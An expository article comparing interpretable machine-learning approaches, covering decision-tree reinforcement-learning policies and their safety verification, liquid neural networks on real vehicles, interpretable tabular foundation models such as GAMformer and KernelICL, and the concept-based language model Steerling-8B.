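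Trees of this size are hardly readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that one can always extract the rules behind a single action of a VIPER tree, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Demirović sets the limit for readability at a depth of three or four, or at most 31 nodes. VIPER found a perfect three-node tree for a version of cart-pole, but that is a much easier task.

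### Training the tree itself

Imitation can also waste a small tree's capacity. Xiong and colleagues explain that if the teacher network's behaviour is too complex for the tree to copy, the tree may use its few tests to reproduce decisions that hardly affect the return. The best small tree may behave quite differently from the best network.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly. This is difficult because a tree's output jumps at each threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't show which way to adjust it. SYMPOL computes a smooth score between 0 and 1 for each test and rounds it to yes or no before acting, so the tree it trains is always the tree it uses. When it updates the tree, it calculates as if the rounding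 had not happened. A neural network estimates future rewards during training but is not part of the finished policy.

The table gives average returns in simulators, where higher is better. The distilled trees come from a simplified version of VIPER.

| Task | Neural network | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot) | −72 | −80 | −75 |
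| Driving out of a valley (MountainCar) | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 241 | −57 | −150 |

After pruning, SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes across the experiments, compared with 292 for the distilled trees. The main rule in the valley tree is easy to understand: accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. But SYMPOL's trees are far worse than the network at landing and clearly worse on the pendulum. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees suit physical relationships less well than tasks with distinct categories. A safe landing depends on height, speed and tilt together, but each test in the tree uses only one variable. In a grid world with lava, however, the tree outscored the network by 0.953 to 0.760.

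Formulas can respond more smoothly than decision trees. A made-up example for cart-pole is "force = 3 × angle + rate of turn". The push grows steadily as the pole leans further. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system in which a neural network proposes such formulas and learns from the resulting rewards. Bastani and colleagues built a three-node cart-pole tree with a linear formula in each leaf.

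A third option is to search all small trees for the one that performs best. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) does this for a fixed list of thresholds and starting states. The software skips any tree that would repeat an earlier run. In the cart-pole task, for example, if the pole never leaned between one and two degrees, moving a threshold from one to two degrees would change nothing. For cart-pole trees of depth two, this reduced the number of trees to run from 2.2 million to 49,000. The result is optimal only for the chosen thresholds and starting states, and the method may be infeasible for machines with many state variables.

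A complete model of the system also makes it possible to shrink an existing tree. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) shrank a tree for a problem with 1.5 million states by 90%, while losing 1% of the optimal performance.

### What reading a policy can reveal

In another of Marton and colleagues' grid worlds, the policy had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and SYMPOL solved it consistently. The tree showed that the policy had learned only to keep an empty square on its left and to avoid lava, which was enough to follow the wall to the goal. Like the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, this fault did no harm in the original test, but the policy got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. Opaque policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by looking at their weights. When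 the researchers retrained the SYMPOL policy with random positions, its tree contained tests for the goal and it solved the new layouts.

A person can check every leaf of a small tree, but the number of cases grows quickly with depth. For a given shape with n tests, there are Pⁿ × Aⁿ⁺¹ possible trees, where P is the number of thresholds to choose from at each test and A is the number of actions. The table uses P = 20 and A = 2.

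| Depth | Tests | Leaves to read | Possible sequences of leaves in 10 steps | Possible trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 80 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 million | 128,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 1.1 billion | 330 billion |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 1.1 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ |

Eight sensible-looking leaves can still combine into an unsafe run, and nobody can read a billion sequences. Software has to do that part.

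### Proving that a tree is safe

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checks whole regions of states at once. Suppose the pole starts at an angle between −0.05 and 0.05 radians, and the tree pushes left below zero and right above it. The software splits this range at zero, applies the matching push to each half and calculates a region certain to contain every resulting state. If all the regions lie within the safe limits, it repeats the process for the next step. The calculated regions are slightly too large, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but the software may raise false alarms.

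Six cart-pole policies earned near-maximum returns, but attempts to prove them safe for 200 steps all failed. One policy failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including one of those states.

VESPA then retrains an unsafe tree, starting half of the practice runs in the regions that led to failure. For the valley task, "safe" means reaching the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. None of the original 60 trees were safe, but 53 were after retraining. The same loop without the targeted starts succeeded for 46 of 60. Much of the benefit therefore came from further training and repeated checks. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. No tree was proved safe for 200 steps, mostly because the software ran out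 of memory.

Such a proof requires known equations of motion, a fixed number of steps and few state variables, but not a tree that people can read. Bastani and colleagues needed under three seconds per state to measure how far the state could change before the 769-node Pong tree would choose a different action. A leading tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

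Readability helps more with repairs. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used software to find that a 31-node decision tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They located the bad decision and added one test at the top of the tree to override it. They then used the software to prove that the repaired tree would never lose, provided the ball started in the upper half of the screen with at least a minimum vertical speed.

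VIPER, SYMPOL and VESPA produced all these results in simulators. A proof about a simulated cart gives little assurance about a real cart that moves differently because of friction or a slow motor.

### Liquid networks on real vehicles

Liquid networks are neural networks whose neurons change their speed of response according to the input. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) gives the equation for a neuron's activity h:

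τ(x, t) × dh/dt = −h + f(x, h).

Here x is the input, f is the level the activity moves towards, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly it moves. If h starts at 0 and f stays at 1, then after a tenth of a second h is about 0.10 when τ is one second, and about 0.63 when τ is a tenth of a second. Because τ depends on the input, a neuron can react quickly to a sudden bend and slowly on a straight road. A later version, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), is faster because it uses a direct formula instead of solving the equation step by step.

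*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes using a liquid network with 19 neurons and 253 connections to keep a real car in its lane. An LSTM, another type of network that carries information from one camera frame to the next, did best on recorded driving data but drove poorly when the researchers disturbed the images.

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) tested neural networks on real drones in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. The networks learned from recordings of a human pilot flying towards objects in a wood. They then had to steer a drone to a red camping chair about ten metres away using only camera images. Each network made 40 flights in each place.

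| Successful flights | Training wood | Another part of the wood | Campus lawn | Brick patio with other chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (opaque) | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Original liquid network | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| CfC liquid network | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |

The CfC network performed much better on the unfamiliar lawn and patio, but the original liquid network made two fewer successful flights than the LSTM on the lawn. The CfC also reached the chair in nine of ten flights from 20 metres and two of ten from 30 metres, while the LSTM failed every time. The experiment compared them only with networks small enough to run on a drone, not with large modern vision models.

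### Readable, or merely small?

Ramin Hasani, who co-led the driving study, says in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the role of every cell in any driving decision can be identified. The network's 19 neurons are easier to study than millions would be, but they receive 32 unnamed features from an ordinary image network, so the path from camera to steering is opaque from the start. The neurons are also unnamed, and they affect each other over time through 253 connections.

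Researchers therefore have to work out each neuron's role afterwards by watching when it responds. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) describes the advantage of compact networks as leaving fewer responses for this post-hoc analysis. Chahine and colleagues likewise used maps of influential image regions to judge whether their networks had understood the task. These liquid networks are small, but they are not interpretable by design. Newer models can also be much larger, and *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) lists a liquid-inspired family with up to 8.3 billion weights.

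A readable policy that works from camera images needs named features, or concepts, as a medical image model does. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses a decision tree to choose the next skill for a robot that handles objects, based on concept scores. As in the medical models, the step from image to concept remains opaque.

### Does a policy carry over to a second task?

Liquid networks came closest to learning a second task. Chahine and colleagues also had trained networks fly from one object to the next and follow a moving target. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained liquid policies on flights to single targets in one simulated indoor scene. The policies then flew a real drone outdoors along routes with several targets. These are still harder versions of the same task, flying towards a visible object, rather than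 a second one.

The trees transferred less. SYMPOL's first tree for a grid world with lava failed when the goal moved within that world, and SYMPOL trained a separate tree for each benchmark. A tree for balancing a pole on a cart tests the pole's angle, but a car in a valley has no pole, so each machine needs its own tree and safety proof.

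## Can one pretrained model serve many kinds of records and show its reasoning?

The readable models for records, images and machines all needed at least some refitting for each new task. Tabular foundation models avoid this through in-context learning. The most accurate of them are opaque, but researchers have built versions that output a curve of each column's effect on the prediction or show which past cases produced it.

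### How TabPFN learns from invented tables

The TabPFN models learn from tables that a computer program makes up. *GAMformer* (Mueller, Siems and colleagues, 2024) explains that the program invents a random set of causal rules, for example that A raises B, and that B and C together determine the outcome. The program generates rows that obey these rules and hides the outcomes of some of them. The network receives the whole table and predicts the hidden outcomes. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.8 produces a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22, while giving it 0.1 produces a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, then moves on to a new table with new rules. Because the rules keep changing, the network has to learn how to find the pattern in whatever table it receives instead of memorising particular rules.

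Write D for the rows with known outcomes, x for a new case and φ for one possible set of rules. A network that minimises the average loss approximates

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ,

which averages the predictions of all possible sets of rules, weighting each by how probable it is given the table. Suppose there were only two sets. One gives a new patient a 90% risk and the other 20%, and the hospital's records make them 75% and 25% probable. The prediction is then 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.725. The network never lists the sets of rules or their probabilities. It has learned to output something close to the final average, so there is no list for anyone to inspect.

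Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model that first compares each value in a table with the rest of its column, to determine whether, for example, a blood pressure of 150 is high for these patients. It then condenses each row into one list of numbers, called an embedding. In the last stage, the model shares information among the past cases and uses them to make a prediction for each new case. It does all this in a single pass through the network. The model can take a million rows if the table has up to 200 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns.

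### Where it stands

TabPFN-3 came out in May 2026 and had a successor by September. The scores below come from Prior Labs' September results on TabArena. Improvability measures the gap to the best method, so smaller is better.

| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 7.0% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,631 | 11.0% |
| RealMLP, a neural network fitted to each table | 1,474 | 14.3% |
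| LightGBM | 1,404 | 16.4% |

Although RealMLP and LightGBM had the benefit of tuning and averaging, TabPFN-3.5 scored 392 points higher than RealMLP, which implies that it should beat RealMLP on about 91% of datasets. TabPFN-3.5 took about two seconds per thousand training rows, while tuning RealMLP took 49 minutes. Google's pretrained model TabFM scored 1,780, so the lead over conventional methods doesn't depend on one company's product.

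The lead is less secure on hospital records. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with boosted trees on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). XGBoost scored higher on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759).

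### GAMformer: a curve for every column in one pass

GAMformer comes from a team that includes developers of both the EBM and TabPFN. It takes a whole table as input, as TabPFN does, but outputs a GAM.

The software divides each column into 64 bins whose limits depend on how the column's values are spread. It encodes each cell by its bin and by the outcome of its row. A 12-layer network then alternates between comparing the columns within a row and comparing the rows within a column. A small decoder turns the result for each column into 64 numbers, one per bin, which form the column's curve.

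To make a prediction, the software looks up one number per column and adds them, as with any GAM. Once the curves exist, prediction no longer requires GAMformer's 50.8 million weights. For a table with ten columns, it requires only 640 numbers per possible outcome.

Mueller and colleagues tested GAMformer on datasets of up to 2,000 rows, where it ranked above an EBM without pair terms. Adding pair terms helped both models slightly and brought them level with XGBoost, while TabPFN ranked first. Average ranks don't show how large the gaps were. A separate version of GAMformer, trained to predict numbers, had a typical error of about $68,200 on California house prices. That was 18% higher than the EBM's $58,000, though Mueller and colleagues describe the EBM's error as only "slightly lower".

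Pretraining helps most when a table has moderately few rows. On an artificial task with 512 rows and 64 columns, GAMformer reached an AUC of 0.95 and the EBM 0.89. With 32 rows instead of 512, GAMformer did no better than guessing (0.49), while the EBM reached 0.63. GAMformer also has difficulty improving its predictions once a table is more than twice as large as those in its pretraining.

GAMformer's pair terms are also harder to read than an EBM's because it multiplies two columns and draws a curve for the product. On a curve for age × heart rate, a 40-year-old with a heart rate of 120 and an 80-year-old with a heart rate of 60 fall on the same point, whereas an EBM's grid would keep them separate.

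### Readable curves from an unreadable fitting procedure

The single-column curves can expose faults in the data. One column in a set of intensive-care records measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. GAMformer's curve shows the risk of death rising as this measure falls, which makes medical sense, but it also shows a sharp dip in risk at about 325. This was the average value, and it had been filled in for patients without a measurement. Doctors had probably not ordered the test for these patients because they seemed well. The EBM's curve also has the dip, but GAMformer's isolates it more precisely.

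GAMformer's curves are faithful because the model computes its output from them. If a doctor flattens the dip, every affected prediction changes by exactly the amount shown. But nobody can follow how the curve got its shape, because 12 layers of opaque computation produce it. With an EBM, an analyst can rerun the fitting to see which patients raised the curve.

The curve may contain assumptions from pretraining. GAMformer's curves were smoother than the EBM's on artificial data, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that pretraining biased the network towards smoothness. A steady rise in risk between ages 60 and 70 might partly reflect the artificial tables used in pretraining rather than the hospital's patients. An analyst can fit an EBM to the same records and compare the curves, but this loses much of the convenience of a single pass.

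### KernelICL: a weighted average of past cases

A lender could instead ask which earlier borrowers a prediction rests on. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, built KernelICL to answer this. They started from TabICL, a foundation model with an architecture similar to TabPFN-3's, and replaced the small opaque network that gives its final answer. The new last step is

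ŷ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ = K(h(x), h(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ K(h(x), h(xⱼ)).

Here yᵢ is the outcome of past case i, h turns a case into its embedding, and K measures how similar two embeddings are. The weights add up to 1. One version uses the Gaussian formula K = exp(−γ × distance²), where γ controls how quickly similarity falls as distance grows.

The table works through three made-up past borrowers with γ = 1.

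| Past borrower | Outcome (1 = default) | Distance from applicant | Similarity K | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.622 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.294 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

The predicted risk of default is 0.622 × 1 + 0.294 × 0 + 0.084 × 1 = 0.706, or 71%. Another version gives equal weight to a fixed number of nearest cases and ignores the rest. With two neighbours, the prediction here would be 50%.

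A real table may have thousands of past cases, so Miftachov and colleagues measure the effective number that carry weight. Their measure, perplexity, is exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight on case i. It equals 5 if five cases share the weight equally. In the example it is about 2.4, or 79% of the three cases.

They tested KernelICL on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Last step of the model | Average accuracy | Share of past cases that count |
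|---|---|---|
| Opaque network on the same kind of embedding | 82.91% | – |
| KernelICL, Gaussian | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| KernelICL, nearest cases, number chosen for each dataset | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| KernelICL, five nearest cases | 81.28% | 0.3% |
| TabICL, average of 32 variants | 83.33% | – |

Replacing the opaque last step lowered accuracy by at most about a tenth of a percentage point when many cases could count toward a prediction. KernelICL was about half a point less accurate than the full TabICL. The paper also reports no statistically significant difference between KernelICL and the leading opaque models, but this is weak evidence that they are equally accurate, because the same test found no significant difference between the Gaussian version and CatBoost, a boosted-tree method that was 1.4 points less accurate.

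The number of cases is the larger problem. One dataset has 19,200 training records of credit-card customers. At the average shares in the table, a prediction there would rest on roughly 2,300 past customers with the nearest-case version and 5,500 with the Gaussian one, too many for a loan officer to read. Five cases are easy to read, but using only five lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, to about the level of boosted trees with default settings.

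### Why are those cases similar?

A list of five past borrowers does not show what they have in common with the applicant. The formula gives their distance from the applicant in the embedding, but the foundation model's opaque layers produce that embedding. Two people whose records look quite different may still be close together in it.

Miftachov and colleagues examined which neighbours KernelICL chose for patients in a diabetes dataset. On average, the five neighbours closely resembled the patient in blood glucose and body mass index, two leading risk factors. Ordinary nearest-neighbour search, which measures distance on the original columns, put less emphasis on those factors. KernelICL was right for 75.3% of patients and the ordinary search for 68.8%. The match with medical knowledge is reassuring, but it is a post-hoc finding about averages, so a doctor can't learn from it why the model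 chose these five people for this patient.

The weights faithfully explain only the last step of the prediction, so they can also mislead someone who asks what would happen if a past record changed. Suppose borrower A had repaid. If the weights in the table stayed the same, the predicted risk would fall from 71% to 8%. But the embedding also depends on the known outcomes, so correcting A's record would change the other borrowers' embeddings as well, and with them all the weights.

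A weighted average therefore reveals less than it may seem to. If a list of weighted cases were enough to make a model interpretable, some of the most accurate opaque models would nearly qualify. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3's last step in classification averages known outcomes, weighted by the network's attention to each past case, and TabPFN-3.5 keeps this design. KernelICL goes further by processing new and past cases identically, so two identical applicants always have a distance of zero.

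### A linear rule for each case

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents TICL³, a model that builds a linear formula for each prediction. TICL³ first fits one linear rule to the whole table. For each new case, it then finds the 400 most similar past cases and fits a linear correction to the rule's errors on them. Adding the rule and the correction gives each column one weight for that case. For example, if the general weight on income is −0.3 and the correction for one applicant is +0.1, that applicant's weight on income is −0.2.

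The model learns from the predictions of TabICLv2, a newer version of TabICL. TabICLv2 also chooses the similar cases. Over 386 evaluations, the model was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it outperformed CatBoost in 266 of them. KernelICL trailed TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.6 points in the same tests. Miftachov and colleagues found a smaller gap, perhaps because KernelICL's settings were fixed in this comparison.

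The weights do not show how the model chose the 400 cases, and much of its accuracy depends on that choice. On ten datasets, the general rule alone was right 76.1% of the time, and the local corrections raised this to 89.9%. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a column with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which cases count as similar. In a faster variant, all the weights were zero for 43.8% of real cases, so the explanation was empty. The predictions for these cases still varied because the opaque part chose between prepared rules.

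### How general are the pretrained models?

TabArena favours pretrained models because its splits are random and few of its tables are large. Only two of its 51 tables have more than 100,000 rows, according to *TabAbax* (2026). BeyondArena, the benchmark from *Beyond IID* (June 2026), tests models on later periods and new groups, and 27 of its 142 tables have more than 100,000 rows.

The June results compare three pretrained models with eight conventional ones. At least one pretrained model significantly outperformed all the conventional models on half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. The pretrained models clearly lost on 42 datasets. They led on small and medium tables with random splits. Tuned trees and ordinary neural networks led on large tables, tables with many columns, and data from later periods or new groups.

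Size explains much of this pattern. Of the datasets with a test on later periods, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. After the researchers accounted for such overlaps, only large size and new groups were still significantly associated with worse results for the pretrained models. Two of the three models did not run on the large tables, so the researchers gave them the scores of an untuned random forest. But TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 did run on these tables and also fell far behind. Several of the researchers helped to build TabPFN or TabICLv2, which makes these unfavourable results more credible. *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026), from another team, likewise finds that pretrained models lead on random splits but not on shifted data.

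Prior Labs has since narrowed the gaps, partly by changing the invented tables. For TabPFN-3.5, it generated more tables that had many columns, columns with many categories, or test cases from a new group. The model improved on TabPFN-3 in every part of BeyondArena. On some of the tests with new groups, Prior Labs also gave its model each row's group, which the benchmark normally removes.

TabPFN is therefore general only in a limited sense. It can handle both loan and pneumonia records because it learned to find patterns in tables on any subject. Its accuracy is less dependable when a table is much larger than those it trained on, or when new cases differ from past ones in ways its invented training tables did not cover.

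The readable alternatives perform fairly well on BeyondArena when tables are small. Eisenberg and colleagues ran its 98 classification datasets with the benchmark's splits but at most 1,600 training rows. TabICLv2 averaged 83.9% accuracy, TICL³ 83.3%, the EBM and Gaussian KernelICL 82.5% each, and CatBoost 82.4%. These averages combine random and shifted splits, so they don't show how much accuracy each model loses under a shift.

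Most of the human work also remains after pretraining. GAMformer has general weights, but it produces a different set of curves for each hospital, and doctors have to check every set for errors like the dip at 325, just as they would after refitting an EBM. KernelICL and TICL³ change which cases they treat as similar when given a new table, and they produce no finished set of curves to check before use.

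## Can a general language model be interpretable by design?

TabPFN and the interpretable models related to it can handle almost any table, but nothing else. A language model is more general because people can put so many tasks into words, from summarising a patient's history to writing a program. It is also harder to make interpretable, because words change meaning with context, while a column in a hospital chart, such as temperature, has a fixed meaning. The word "cold", for example, may describe the weather, an illness or a person's manner. Guide Labs added a layer of concepts, many of them named, to a large language model. OpenAI removed most of the connections from small models so that people could trace the remaining ones.

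### How Steerling-8B scores a word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the token for a position, a large neural network called a transformer condenses the surrounding text into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. An ordinary model then scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing h with a stored list of numbers for that token. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it.

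Steerling-8B has a concept module between the transformer and this last comparison. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the module estimates from h how strongly each concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. It has 33,732 known concepts, with names such as "Risk and Danger", and 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model develops during training without any labels. Each concept has its own list of numbers, called its embedding. The module multiplies each embedding by the concept's strength and adds up the results, which gives k̂ for the known concepts and û for the unknown ones. A residual ε holds whatever these two sums miss:

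h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û.

The output layer multiplies h̄ by the stored list W_y of each token y. This step is linear, so the score splits exactly into three parts:

score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

Each concept contributes its strength times the match between its embedding and W_y. Suppose the model has to continue "The heart pumps" with one of two candidates. The numbers are made up.

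| Source | Strength | Contribution to "blood" | Contribution to "water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: human anatomy | 0.9 | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.70 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Known concept: plumbing | 0.2 | 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10 | 0.2 × 4.0 = 0.80 |
| An unknown concept | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| Residual | – | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Total | | 3.50 | 2.50 |

A lead of one point gives "blood" a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Setting the anatomy concept to zero and changing nothing else makes the totals 0.80 and 2.05, and lowers the probability of "blood" to 22%. A reader can calculate this change before making it. The list of contributions is fairly short, because the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position.

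Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked positions within blocks of 64 tokens, a method called diffusion, rather than writing strictly from left to right. It is therefore trained on texts with missing words. Hiding a word in the prompt to see how much it mattered gives the model a familiar kind of input, as the validity condition for a faithful explanation requires.

### Where the concept names come from

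Nobody had a list of concepts for a trillion words of text, so Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to make one. Atlas extracted hundreds of millions of short tags from documents and merged them into the known concepts. It then labelled about 11 billion passages with the concepts they contain.

A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word. During training, the software therefore combines the strengths k at all positions in the passage into one probability that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − ∏(1 − k). For example, strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three positions give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. The software then compares this probability with the label and adjusts the model.

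Guide Labs asked nine people to look at the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. They recognised a coherent idea in 55% of their responses and found only noise in 17%. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of closely related concepts.

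The typical words in this study came from the labelled text, so the study supports the list of names rather than the model's use of them. To test the model itself, the developers took the words that each concept's embedding promotes most strongly and asked another language model to rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which is encouraging for typical cases, but many concepts could still have names that fit only loosely.

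### What the scaling runs found

To measure the cost of the concept module, Guide Labs trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without the module. It then fitted curves of the form

loss = a × C^α,

where the loss measures errors in predicting text and C is the amount of training computation. For diffusion models, α was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it. Doubling the computation would therefore lower the loss by about 3.6% without the module and 4.9% with it. For left-to-right models, the values of α were −0.060 and −0.070.

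The module's list of concepts has a fixed size, so it takes up about 89% of the weights in a 10-million-weight model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This hurts very small models most, which makes the curve look steeper as models grow. The faster improvement with the module therefore doesn't mean that concepts help a model learn. Guide Labs concludes that the module imposes a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

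The runs support this conclusion only over the range they covered, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times as many as the largest run. Guide Labs compared the finished model with other developers' models, not with a matching opaque model trained on the same data, so the size of the offset at 8 billion weights is an extrapolation. The curve fitted to the small runs predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, slightly worse than predicted but close for such a long extrapolation.

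### How capable is the finished model?

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The averages below cover seven benchmarks. The table also shows scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge of school and university subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

| Model | Average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
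| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling-8B is 6.2 points behind the six peers' average of 57.8 and 15.7 behind the best of them. It leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. Without that benchmark, its average would be 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during the last stage of training, which used a mixture with much more mathematics, so the lead probably reflects the training data more than the design.

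Some of the deficit is also unrelated to interpretability. The developers hid too many words late in the main training run, which lowered the MMLU score, and they included too little mathematics and code. The last stage repaired much of the damage, but the model still solves only 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. LLaDA is the closest model in design because it also uses diffusion. It matches Steerling-8B on everyday reasoning (70.5 against 70.3 on the HellaSwag benchmark) and scores far higher on MMLU and GSM8K. Because the models also differ in data, computation and training mistakes, nobody can tell from this table how many points the concept module lowered the scores by.

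These peers are also weak by the standards of late 2026. All six are small models released between 2023 and early 2025. Today's strongest models solve nearly all school-level word problems, and developers test them on research mathematics and programming jobs that would take a person a day. Steerling-8B scores 8.0% on the harder of the two mathematics benchmarks in the comparison. Its results show that a small model can have a readable last layer and still perform respectably, but they are no evidence that a readable model could match the leading opaque ones.

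### What the exact split leaves unexplained

The split explains only the last step, a limit Guide Labs accepts. In the heart example, a reader learns that the anatomy concept had a strength of 0.9 but not how the transformer computed that value.

The concepts are also mostly topics. In one of the developers' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". Someone checking the advice learns the passage's topic and that it addresses the reader, but not why the model recommends diversifying. A doctor who asked whether two drugs are safe together would have the same problem, because the same list of medical topics could accompany a right or wrong answer.

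Even in the last step, the residual is a problem because it contains everything the concepts miss. Adding it back restores the hidden state exactly, so the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without a concept module. One could split any opaque model's hidden state this way. Steerling-8B differs in its training, which pushes the two concept sums to reproduce as much of the hidden state as possible and randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model relies on it less. Editing a concept changes the output only if the software holds the residual fixed, because a recalculated residual would cancel the edit.

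Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a score by adding the sizes of the known and unknown parts and dividing by the total size of those parts and the residual. The average share is 87.6%. For "blood" in the example, the known concepts contribute 2.60, the unknown one 0.60 and the residual 0.30, so the share is 3.20 / 3.50, or 91%. The known concepts alone account for only 74%. The published average also counts unknown concepts, which have no names, so a high value doesn't mean that a person can read most of the score.

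An earlier version of the design had no residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described interpretability as a fixed tax and reported only small gaps in accuracy between models with and without the module. Guide Labs also trained a smaller model both with and without the residual. On HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it, so the developers kept it. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), the announcement of the finished model, reports that removing the residual after training has only a small effect on several tasks. The two results are compatible, since a model may need the residual while it learns and depend on it less afterwards. Even so, the small offset in the later scaling runs was measured on a design that lets some information bypass the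 concepts, and a strict bottleneck would probably have a larger one.

### Could training on explanations produce misleading ones?

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that the developers train the model's concept scores to match human labels. The post compares this to training a model on the signal people use to inspect it. The scores might then look right without affecting the model's decisions.

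The design answers this objection for the last step. A concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces the score, so it directly affects the output, whatever the reason for its strength. Guide Labs points out that the predicted and observed effects of changing a concept are identical at this step, so the test of whether they agree needs no margin for error.

The objection is stronger when applied to the concepts' names. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its numerical contribution would be correct, but its name would leave out part of what the concept measures. This is leakage, as in the medical image models, and training on labels doesn't rule it out. A concept's strength can match the "sports" label in every passage and still be slightly higher when the text is about a woman.

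The developers' main protection is to replace the predicted known concepts with the labels during part of the training, so that the output layer learns to work with scores that can't contain anything extra. They did this at every step at first and later at half of them. In a small test, lowering the proportion to zero during the main training run reduced the match between concepts and names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. They still lowered it to zero in the last stage of training, because no labels are available when people use the model. The match barely changed (3.73 before and 3.77 after), but this measure is based only on the words each concept promotes and would not detect a little hidden information in the strengths. A better test would be to try to predict an unrelated fact, such as a person's gender, from the exact strength of "sports" in passages with the same label.

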